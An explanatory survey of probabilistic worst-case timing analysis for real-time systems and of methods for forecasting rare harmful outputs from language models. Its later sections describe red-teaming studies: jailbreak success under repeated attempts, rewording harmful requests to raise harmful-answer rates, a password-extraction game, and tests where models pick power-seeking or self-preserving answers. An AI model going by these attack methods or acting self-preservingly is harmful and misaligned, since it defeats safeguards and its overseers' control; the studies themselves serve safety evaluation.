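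The fitted Gumbel curve is smooth, but a program can only finish at certain times. In one of Griffin and Burns's examples, the running time is always a multiple of five cycles. A run that has not finished by cycle 6 can't finish before cycle 10, so the true chance of still running is the same at cycle 9 as at cycle 6. The curve keeps falling between those cycles and can drop below the true chance. A few cycles hardly matter, but if the program repeats a routine that takes a million cycles, the gap can be a noticeable fraction of a second. Griffin and Burns suggest raising the curve by pairing each measured time with the exceedance probability of the next shorter one. This makes the estimate safe against this error but too high almost everywhere.

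The theorem's premise is also slightly false here. A running time is a whole number of cycles and, for a real-time program on an ordinary processor, has a largest possible value. With enough runs, the maximum observed time would reach the WCET and stay there, but the theorem excludes cases where the maximum settles on a single fixed value. EVT can therefore only approximate the tail of such a program's running-time distribution.

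Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. One run leaves data in the cache that can speed up or slow down the next. In a flight control system, each output changes the aircraft's velocity, which is an input to the next run. Runs also come from different distributions if, for example, a program handles even-numbered inputs by one method and odd-numbered inputs by another. Griffin and Burns point to earlier experiments in which EVT predicted the effects of branch prediction well but did much worse on a sorting program, whose work depends on the order of its input.

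Engineers can remove some dependence between runs by resetting the processor between tests or by shuffling the tests of several programs together. They can also look for correlations, though finding none doesn't prove that the runs are independent. Testing only the slowest path through the program would address the problem of mixed distributions, but finding that path is much of the original problem. Griffin and Burns therefore propose sorting the runs into groups, for example by the number of instructions and cache misses, then fitting a curve to each group and taking the highest estimate.

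### Caches that choose at random

Supporters of the method also proposed changing the processor. In most caches, an item's address determines which small part of the cache, called a set, can hold it. Two items that share a set may keep evicting each other. The addresses depend on how engineers assemble the program, so every test of one build uses the same layout. Mezzetti, Ziccardi and colleagues point out in *Randomized Caches Can Be Pretty Useful to Hard Real-Time Systems* that even a small later change can move everything in memory and make the old measurements worthless.

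With random placement, the processor randomly assigns addresses to cache sets at the start of each run. It can also choose at random which item to evict. Each possible layout therefore has the same probability on the test bench as in flight. As long as the engineers clear the cache between runs and account for the effects of inputs, the cache's contribution to running time is independent and identically distributed across runs by design.

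Random eviction also reduces some sudden jumps in running time. Suppose a loop reads five items in turn and the cache holds four. A cache that evicts the least recently used item always removes the one the loop reads next, so every read is slow. With random eviction, four of the five reads on the second pass each have at least a 32% chance of being fast.

### A slow layout that the tests miss

Suppose the program with the Gumbel curve runs on such a processor, and one cache layout, with a chance of 10⁻⁴ per run, adds 1,000 cycles. A campaign of 1,000 runs misses this layout about 90% of the time, because 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. If it does, the engineers fit the curve as before and report that a run exceeds 1,414 cycles with probability 10⁻⁹. The true probability is about 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times higher. At 100 runs a second, the program exceeds 1,414 cycles about every 100 seconds,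 instead of every 116 days as the reported probability implies.

The usual statistical assumptions hold here. The runs are independent and identically distributed, so tests for dependence will correctly find none. The limit theorem also holds, since the far tail has a Gumbel shape shifted by 1,000 cycles, but 1,000 runs are far too few for their maxima to resemble that limit. The correct time at an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁹ is about 2,230 cycles.

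This is the central objection in Reineke's *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems* (2014). His example is a loop that reads two items alternately (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*) from a cache in which each set holds one item. If random placement puts *a* and *b* in different sets, only the first two reads are slow. If it puts them in the same set, every read is slow. No intermediate outcome is possible. With a million sets, each run has a one-in-a-million chance of being the slow case, so 10,000 runs have less than a 1% chance of including it.

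A program that reads *a* once and then only *b* never has more than two slow reads. In more than 99% of campaigns, its measurements look exactly like those of the alternating loop, so the method must either give both programs the same estimate or reject both in its statistical checks. A shared estimate will be either far too high for this program or too low to be safe for the loop.

Reineke admits that a cache with a million sets is unrealistic, but a loop over four items causes a similar problem in a cache with 100 sets that hold three items each. The chance that all four items land in the same set is (1/100)³, again one in a million.

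He also criticises a static version of the method, in which analysts calculate the probabilities from a model of the processor. If a program makes ten alternating reads of *a* and *b* through a cache with 100 one-item sets, the first two reads are always slow, and each of the other eight has a 1% chance of being slow. Analysts who treat those eight as independent will calculate a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that all of them are slow. The actual chance is 1%, because all eight are slow whenever *a* and *b* are placed in the same set.

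His other objection is that random eviction wastes effort. The early form of the method required engineers to clear the cache before each run and to keep input-dependent memory accesses out of it. Under those restrictions, a cache that evicts the least recently used item behaves identically on every run of a given path, so one measurement is enough to find its worst behaviour on that path, whereas a randomized cache needs hundreds of measurements.

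Mezzetti and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the method, replied in 2015 that the objection about rare layouts was valid against the original version, but that a later technique called Heart of Gold addresses it. Engineers first work out how likely the bad layouts are, then either do more runs or make those layouts more likely during testing, until the chance of missing them all is below the required limit.

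In the example above, engineers need about 207,000 runs to get the chance of missing the slow layout below 10⁻⁹. If they can raise the layout's chance of occurring to 1% during testing, they need about 2,060. Without such changes, 1,000 runs reliably catch layouts with more than about a 2% chance of occurring. Layouts with a chance below 10⁻⁹ are too rare to matter, but the method can miss anything in between.

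This repairs the method for causes of delay whose probability engineers can calculate. A randomized cache is a good candidate because its designers chose the probabilities. The method also loses some of its appeal, since engineers can no longer treat the processor as a black box. They can't calculate the probability of a slow state that nobody has thought of, so they can't work out how many runs they would need to observe it.

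Mezzetti and colleagues answer that in most real caches the single measurement holds for only one memory layout. They add that static analysis has to count a disastrous layout in full however rare it is, whereas a probabilistic method can weight it by its probability. They recommend randomized caches where engineers would use measurement anyway, and say that elsewhere it is unclear which approach is better. Reineke accepts that randomization might make systems more robust. He was right on the narrower point that a few hundred runs and a good fit are not enough, and his opponents agreed.

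### Randomness in the system and ignorance about it

A probability of 10⁻⁹ can also mean two different things. Davis, Burns and Griffin (2017) explain this in *On the Meaning of pWCET Distributions and their use in Schedulability Analysis* using two imaginary systems, each of which takes ten inputs with values from 1 to 6.

System A takes 40 cycles if its inputs add up to an odd number. If the sum is even, it executes ten instructions that each take a random 1 to 6 cycles, so its running time behaves like the total of ten dice. System B contains no randomness. It looks up its running time in a fixed table with an entry for each of the roughly 60 million input combinations. The table lists the total of every possible roll of ten dice in scrambled order, except that half the entries are 40 instead.

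Ten dice total more than 57 about once in a million rolls. When System A takes 58 cycles on an even input, it does so by chance, and the next run still has about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 57 cycles. In System B, about 33 entries in the table exceed 57 cycles, and anyone who supplies one of those input combinations will get a slow run every time.

For System A, the probability describes the system itself, but for System B it describes how confident the engineers can be that the WCET is no more than 57 cycles. A single run of 58 cycles reduces that confidence to zero. Three slow runs in a row therefore have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ in System A, but in System B they may be as likely as one slow run, because a controller in a steady state can receive the same inputs repeatedly.

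The slow cache layout works the same way. With random placement, one run in 10,000 is slow. On an ordinary processor, the same odds could mean that one build in 10,000 has the slow layout, and every run of that build is slow in every car that uses it. A braking system may cope with an occasional late run, but not if every run is late. Davis and colleagues describe randomized hardware as a trade in which engineers accept more randomness in the system to reduce their ignorance about it. They leave open whether the trade is worthwhile and whether engineers need a static analysis to show that no ignorance remains.

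### Two recent attempts on ordinary processors

Most engineers don't have a randomized processor. Two studies from 2026 fitted tail models to programs on ordinary ones and drew very different conclusions.

*Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) examines software that helps a self-driving vehicle locate itself by matching laser scans to a map. Takano fitted 18 tail models, each to the slowest 5% of 1,000 runs. Conditions were favourable, because each series repeated one fixed input on an isolated processor core. Even so, the correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent runs. One of the 18 models also failed to match the data it was fitted to. Takano had decided to extrapolate only if these checks passed, and so published the longest observed times but no estimate for an exceedance probability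 of 10⁻⁹. One rejected Gumbel fit gave a plausible-looking estimate, only 6.5% above the observed maximum.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates people's body positions from radar, with five settings that trade accuracy for speed. The researchers had already set a time limit for each setting by adding 5% to a high percentile of measured times. As a check, they used extreme value theory to fit tail models to 10,000 runs per setting and estimated the time that a run would exceed with a probability of 10⁻⁶. These estimates were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds (2–3%) above the original limits. All five fitted shape parameters were negative, which suggests that the execution times have an upper limit.

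In four of the five settings, the EVT figure exceeded the deadline. In one of these, it was 45.3 milliseconds against a deadline of 45. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their limits are not certificates, and that a margin of about 8% would bring the EVT figures within the deadlines.

The second study required much less extrapolation. Going from 10,000 runs to a probability of 10⁻⁶ is a factor of about 100, whereas going from 1,000 runs to 10⁻⁹ is a factor of a million. Radar frames from the same recording tend to resemble one another, so these running times may not be independent either. Takano's refusal to publish a number is easier to defend, though less convenient.

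In the radar study, Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of changed conditions by running other programs on the remaining cores to put heavy load on the memory and cache. The longest run at the 45-millisecond setting then took 46.8 milliseconds, and 2.1% of runs missed the deadline. The fit, which applied only to a program running alone, had put the chance of exceeding 45.3 milliseconds at one in a million.

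Researchers call this problem representativeness, meaning how closely the conditions and inputs of a test match those the system will meet in use. Cazorla and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019 and found work on it for processors with randomized hardware and for ordinary processors with randomized software, but none for ordinary processors with unmodified software. EVT also doesn't help with the failed sensor in the two-step program, because every run on the bench takes 90 cycles and there is no tail to fit.

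### Probability inequalities instead of a fitted curve

Engineers can avoid choosing a family of curves, or deciding where the tail begins, by using an inequality that holds for every distribution. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, start from a form of Chebyshev's inequality. If *X* is the running time and *f* is a function that is never negative and never decreases, then

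P(*X* ≥ *b*) ≤ E[*f*(*X*)] ÷ *f*(*b*)

where E denotes the average over all runs. With *f*(*X*) = *X*, a program that averages 1,000 cycles takes 2,000 or more on at most half of its runs. This is true but useless. An earlier method gets much lower bounds by using powers, *f*(*X*) = *X*^*k*, and taking the lowest result over many values of *k*.

Averages of high powers are very sensitive to outliers. If one run in 10,000 takes ten times as long as the others, that run roughly doubles the average fourth power and multiplies the average eighth power by about 10,000. For one program in a self-driving system, the earlier method's estimate at a probability of 10⁻³ was about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues replace the power of *X* with a power of arctan(*X*/*d*) or tanh(*X*/*d*), where *d* is an adjustable scale. Both functions level off for large values, so an outlier adds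 little more to the average than any other slow run.

They tested this on 12 artificial distributions, where they could compute the right answer, and found no underestimates at probabilities down to 10⁻¹⁵. They then took five programs from a self-driving system and used 10,000 runs of each to estimate the execution time exceeded with a probability of 10⁻⁵. They compared these estimates with a million recorded runs, which took about two weeks. The arctan estimates were 12–37% too high, and the earlier method's were 12–43% too high. The results are respectable, but the real programs required extrapolating by a factor of only about ten.

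The inequality holds for the true average, but engineers have only a sample average. Suppose every run in a campaign takes exactly 1,000 cycles. With *k* = 60, the formula bounds the chance of reaching 1,414 cycles at (1,000/1,414)⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, and increasing *k* can make the bound arbitrarily small. Toba and colleagues limit *k* to guard against this, which helps when the sample is small but representative. If the campaign has missed a slow cache layout, however, the sample average omits the slow runs that layout would cause, and the bound can be as wrong as a fitted curve. Toba and colleagues name collecting representative samples as a key objective for future work.

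## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not show up in the tests, but users will encounter it thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to predict such failures from the tests. Their method draws on extreme value theory (EVT) and assumes a Gumbel tail, as the original form of probabilistic timing analysis did.

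Timing engineers get a number from every run, so they can learn something about slow runs even from ordinary ones. Red-teamers usually record only whether a response was harmful, so after a thousand refusals in a row they have nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's sampled output shows a given behaviour in response to that query. A model may refuse one query 99 times in 100 and another 9,999 times in 10,000. Testers who try each query once will probably see two refusals, although the first query is a hundred times more likely to get a harmful answer.

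### From ten scores to a forecast

The testers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Riskier queries get higher scores. The inner logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. The outer one ensures that every score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, however far the testers extrapolate.

They then rank the queries by score. Among 999 queries, the highest score has a rank frequency of 1/1,000, and the tenth highest has 10/1,000, or 1/100. The testers fit a straight line through the ten highest scores,

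log(rank frequency) = *aψ* + *b*

and extend it to much lower frequencies.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 999 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.67% and the tenth riskiest has 0.0045%. The eight queries ranked between them lie exactly on the line through these two, which has *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −12.25.

| One query in | −log *p* | Score *ψ* | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
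| 100 (tested) | 10 | −2.30 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 5 | −1.61 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | −0.92 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | −0.22 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.625 | 0.47 | 54% |

On this line, −log *p* halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Other data would give a different factor, but the factor would still be the same for every tenfold increase.

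Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, which is 29% for 100,000 queries in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. In this example, about one query in 700,000 is above 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the *n* queries once. For 100,000 queries it is about 99%, with about four failures on average. Testers who collected one response to each of the original 999 queries would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any failure.

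Jones and colleagues assume the straight line, which corresponds to a Gumbel tail, and defend it by analogy. A language model's average error falls along a similar line as developers train it for longer, and drawing more queries is like searching longer for a high elicitation probability. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the main evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

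For each of 19 dangerous substances, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to extract information about it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for another 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now several generations old.

In most experiments, a failure meant that the model output one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate the probability of that sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of responses. However, a response that gave the same information in other words did not count as a failure.

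They compared the line with a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. Each error in the table is the average difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten on average.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
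| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, error | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better throughout, and its forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000.

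Such errors arise easily when probabilities are tiny, though in absolute terms the errors averaged less than two percentage points. Suppose the riskiest of 999 queries has −log *p* = 50, and the testers forecast the riskiest of 100,000. The forecast probability is about 4 in a million if −log *p* halves at each tenfold step, but about 3 in a billion if it shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. A small error in the slope therefore changes the forecast more than a thousandfold.

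The forecasts were closer in a smaller but more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted every response that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also tested failures that nobody is trying to cause. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might give its assistant, and asked whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

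All these results assume, as the researchers acknowledge, that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt their queries to the model. The experiments forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts for billions of queries would need "only … slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, the same as going from 1,000 timing runs to a probability of 10⁻⁹, where small errors in the shape of the tail made a large difference. In their own experiments, the forecasts generally got worse as the number of later queries grew.

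### Cheaper estimates for a single query

An accurate forecast depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

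Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample responses from this version, and correct for the change:

estimate of *p* = average of [*h* × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)]

Here *h* is 1 if a judge model calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 20% ÷ 2,000, or 0.01%. About 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version would be harmful, while testers who sampled 500 responses from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

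Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The correction works because the testers know the probabilities, as engineers do when they make a randomized cache's bad layouts more likely during testing. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate the probabilities of its outputs. But the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives. The judge can also be wrong, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

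*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate by plain sampling. One approach it describes breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an event requires nine steps, and each has a 10% chance given the steps before it, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

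Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that the methods of Jones and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues provide estimates without guarantees. Their own method searches the tree of possible responses to one fixed prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Suppose it finds two harmful openings, with probabilities of 3 in a million and 2 in a million, and neither is the start of the other. If a harmful opening makes the whole response harmful whatever follows, the true probability of a harmful response is at least 5 in a million. This holds however poor the search was, as long as the judge is right about both openings. But like a high-water mark, it is only a lower bound, so it can't show that the model is safe.

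### When the test set lacks a kind of query

Measuring the tested queries more accurately doesn't improve a forecast if the dangerous queries are of a different kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where the errors in these forecasts come from.

Chance alone tends to make the forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its frequency, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed frequency, so scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. This fits Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst-query risk, which were too high about two-thirds of the time.

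Missing a kind of query in the test set has the opposite effect. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind with an elicitation probability of 90%. A test set of 999 queries contains none of these about 90% of the time, just as 1,000 timing runs usually missed the slow cache layout. The testers then fit the same line as before and forecast that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 8.2%, when the true figure is 90%. The ten highest scores lie close to the line, so checking the fit doesn't reveal the problem.

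Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this error in real conversations, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of messages people had sent to chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, 250 prompts were used to forecast the highest score among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

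Jones and colleagues had far fewer underestimates, probably because their test was easier. One language model, following one set of instructions, wrote all the queries about a given substance, so a small sample was likely to include most of the kinds of query in the larger set. Queries from real users and attackers are more varied.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum reduce forecasting errors by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

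The main experiment used a harmless stand-in for jailbreaking, in which the system prompt gives a small model a password and tells it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts that tried to extract the password were moderately difficult for the model to resist. About one in 300 was a much stronger attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and statistical corrections to the forecast, alone or together, reduced it by less than a factor of 6.

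In a second experiment, a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and layouts with many traps were rare. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training to improve task performance did. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised the factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training with the same correction.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming less safe. When the researchers trained without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked adjustments that would raise a query's risk, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer hardly needs to forecast a probability that low, and ordinary safety training reduced it by about as much. A version of the method that changed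 the model very little is a better test of whether the method improves predictability apart from reducing risk. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts.

Randomizing a cache is a close parallel, since it also changes the system so that a simple statistical method describes it better. Randomized caches have an important advantage, because their layouts have the same probabilities in flight as on the test bench. Training can smooth a model's response to the kinds of query in the training set, but it doesn't determine which queries people will send. The researchers could straighten the tail in the password game because they had examples of the strong attacks, and a developer who has such examples can also add them to the tests. Training the model this way is therefore most useful when a developer has one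 large collection of queries and needs many later forecasts from small samples of similar ones.

### Bounds within a specified distribution

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) avoid extrapolation. They argue that testers can find a catastrophic conversation for any language model if the space of conversations is large enough, so asking whether one exists doesn't help compare models. They instead ask how likely a catastrophic answer is in a conversation drawn from a distribution that the testers specify.

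Their method, C3LLM, starts with a harmful goal and 100 related but milder questions. The researchers define a rule for drawing sequences of these questions, sample 50 conversations, and have a judge model decide whether any answer gives away the harmful information. They then use a standard formula for proportions to compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation drawn under the rule gives it away. The table shows the median interval over 40 cybercrime goals for two of the four rules they tried.

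| Model | Questions at random, some with a jailbreak added | Questions chosen in response to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These intervals are more informative than an attack success rate alone because they include the uncertainty and specify the population of conversations. They can also cover an attacker who reacts to the model, provided the testers write the attacker's strategy into the rule beforehand. But the same model can get very different intervals under different rules. Claude Sonnet 4 looks considerably safer when the questions are random than when they are adapted to its refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 looks safer when they are adapted. A rule that nobody tried could give a higher failure rate for either model.

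An Amazon summary of the paper, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, criticises ordinary benchmarks for lacking "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks". C3LLM doesn't bound the worst case either. Each interval describes an average over conversations, and the published medians don't show the goals on which a model did worst. The upper limits are also high. Nova Premier's limit of 7.1% corresponds to no failures in 50 conversations, so a sample of that size can't give a lower one.

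### What a forecast says about an attacker

Both C3LLM and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are suited to claims that the probability of harm over a stated pattern of use is below some *p*. C3LLM supports such a claim with a stated confidence, but only for fairly large values of *p* unless testers sample far more conversations. The forecasts can cover much smaller values of *p* but have no confidence limits, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

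Neither method supports the claim that no input causes the harm. The straight line implies the opposite, because the highest elicitation probability on that line approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. In the invented example, one query in a billion would elicit the harm about 93% of the time.

A claim about an attacker with a stated budget is harder to judge. If the attacker draws queries at random from the tested distribution, the forecast for *n* queries applies directly to a budget of *n*. For an attacker who keeps repeating a fixed attack, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* offers a neighbouring forecast. It predicts the attack success rate (ASR) after *N* attempts per request from the rate after a smaller number *n*:

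ASR after *N* = 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The testers estimate *α* from how the success probability varies between requests. If 40% of requests fail within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, about 70% should fail within 1,000. In the paper's experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by about 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, each fit holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the 15th.

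A determined attacker who gets a promising answer will change the query and try again, and so can reach in a few dozen steps a query that random sampling would produce once in a million draws. Angell and colleagues show that wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. In a test on 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests, and for 61% when they used the riskiest rewording of each. They chose those rewordings with estimates that require the model's parameters, so an attacker without access to the parameters would need more attempts.

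In the same experiment, the researchers also put 30% of the reworded requests in a test set and accurately predicted the chance of encountering a query above a given risk level among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every remaining request had other versions of itself in the test set. The result shows that forecasts can work for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that they can work for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

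Attackers can also share what they find. In the invented example, a query with a 54% chance of success is a one-in-a-million event only until someone publishes it. After that, anyone can send it as often as they like. The same is true of a slow input to the table-based system that Davis and colleagues imagined. Testers can measure the randomness in a model's responses because it is a property of the system, but the rarity of a dangerous query only describes how people have chosen their queries so far.

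Jones and colleagues reply that a search for bad queries can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it covers the wrong queries or stops too early. This is a good reason to use forecasts alongside red-teaming, and forecasts can also help direct the red-teaming itself. When the researchers used forecasts to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from a better one, they picked the more productive option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed more than a hundredfold. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

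The case for forecasting is strongest for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a bad answer to an unusual but innocent question. Ordinary users don't search for the model's weakest point, so their past queries are a reasonable guide to their future ones. Jones and colleagues also suggest refitting the line to live traffic after release, which would let a developer see the risk rising as people's habits change. But a new kind of attack would not affect the line until someone had used it.

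## The case for containing failures

Proofs, safety margins and forecasts are all attempts to estimate the worst case reliably. Engineers can also assume that some run will exceed the estimate, and design the system so that little harm follows. Graydon and Bate argue that a safety case for a critical system has to cover both the estimate and what happens if a run exceeds it. In their view, a high-water mark with a margin is not enough when a missed deadline could be catastrophic, and static analysis isn't always available, because some processors have no tool that models them.

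### Watchdogs and fallbacks

Graydon and Bate use the term "health monitoring" for detecting an overrun, keeping it from disturbing other functions and starting a recovery. The simplest detector is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that resets the processor unless the software restarts the count in time. Software can also respond less drastically, for example by resending the previous commands to the valves when a braking calculation is late.

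The right response to a missed deadline depends on how good the timing estimate is. If a trustworthy analysis shows that overruns are extremely unlikely, a missed deadline probably means that a hardware fault has disrupted the computation, and a reset is reasonable. If the engineers have only a high-water mark from too few tests, some fault-free runs will also be late, and a reset may make things worse.

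Suppose a watchdog allows the two-step program 100 cycles, above the measured 90. When the sensor fails, the program needs 110 cycles, so the watchdog resets the processor. The sensor is still broken after the reset, so the program overruns again and the resets never stop. Without the watchdog, each answer would have been 10 cycles late.

Graydon and Bate complain that neither the aviation standard DO-178B nor the car standard ISO 26262 connects the quality of the timing estimate with the choice of recovery. They make that connection in stages in their own braking example. The anti-lock function should act within 50 milliseconds of a wheel locking, but they can't show this with enough confidence. So they add a looser deadline of 200 milliseconds, which they can show with more confidence because the system restarts any task that stops making progress. If that fails, the system can reset the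 processor, and as a last resort it switches the anti-lock function off and lights a warning on the dashboard. The driver can still stop the car because the brakes are mainly hydraulic.

This works because the car has a tolerable state to fall back on. An aircraft that depends on its computers for control can't switch them off in flight. But Akesson and colleagues found in their survey that many systems do have some slack.

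### Two time budgets for one task

Mixed-criticality scheduling applies the same idea to programs of unequal importance that share a processor. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) observes that time limits tend to be larger when engineers need more confidence in them. He therefore proposes giving a task several limits, each with its own level of confidence.

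In an invented example, a brake controller and a dashboard display each have to run once every 10 milliseconds, with the controller going first.

| | Low-confidence budget (measured) | High-confidence budget (proven) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | 4 ms | 7 ms |
| Display | 5 ms | 8 ms |
| Total | 9 ms | 15 ms |

If the engineers insist on proven bounds for both tasks, they need a faster processor. With two budgets, they can keep the current one. Normally both tasks finish within 9 milliseconds. If the controller is still running after 4 milliseconds, the scheduler cancels the display's turn so that the controller can use its full 7 milliseconds. The proof guarantees that the controller meets its deadline, but only measurements support the claim that the display meets its own.

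The scheduler also has to stop the display after 5 milliseconds, or a bug in the display could delay the controller's next run. Vestal explains that avionics systems get a highly trustworthy time limit for untrustworthy software by enforcing the limit with a clock. The cut-off is a proven bound on how long the display occupies the processor, and it requires no analysis of the display's code, but it doesn't guarantee that the display finishes its work.

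In the three avionics systems Vestal examined, the enforced limits were on average 21%, 34% and 72% above the longest measured times. He calculated that his methods would let all execution times grow by 11% to 59% more than traditional analysis allowed before a task missed its deadline. He calls the results suggestive. The systems' developers had not collected their data for this purpose, so he had to guess the low budgets.

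Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, note that some versions of the scheme never restart the tasks they drop. Few tasks are unimportant enough to drop for good, and developers told them in confidence that some critical functions take input from less critical ones. They also want designers to explain what happens if an important task exceeds even its high budget. Bate, Griffin and Lesage (2020), in *Establishing Confidence and Understanding Uncertainty in Real-Time Systems*, say they know of no earlier work on showing that either budget is reliable. Researchers usually assume that the high budget comes from a pessimistic analysis, but in industry both may come from the same measurements.

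### A simple second channel

Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* describes a system in which two channels, on separate computers, process the same inputs. Channel A runs the complete software on a processor with all its advanced features, and engineers estimate its timing by measurement. The strong claim applies to channel B, which runs only the critical functions on a simpler design that static analysis can handle. The system fails only if both channels miss the same deadline.

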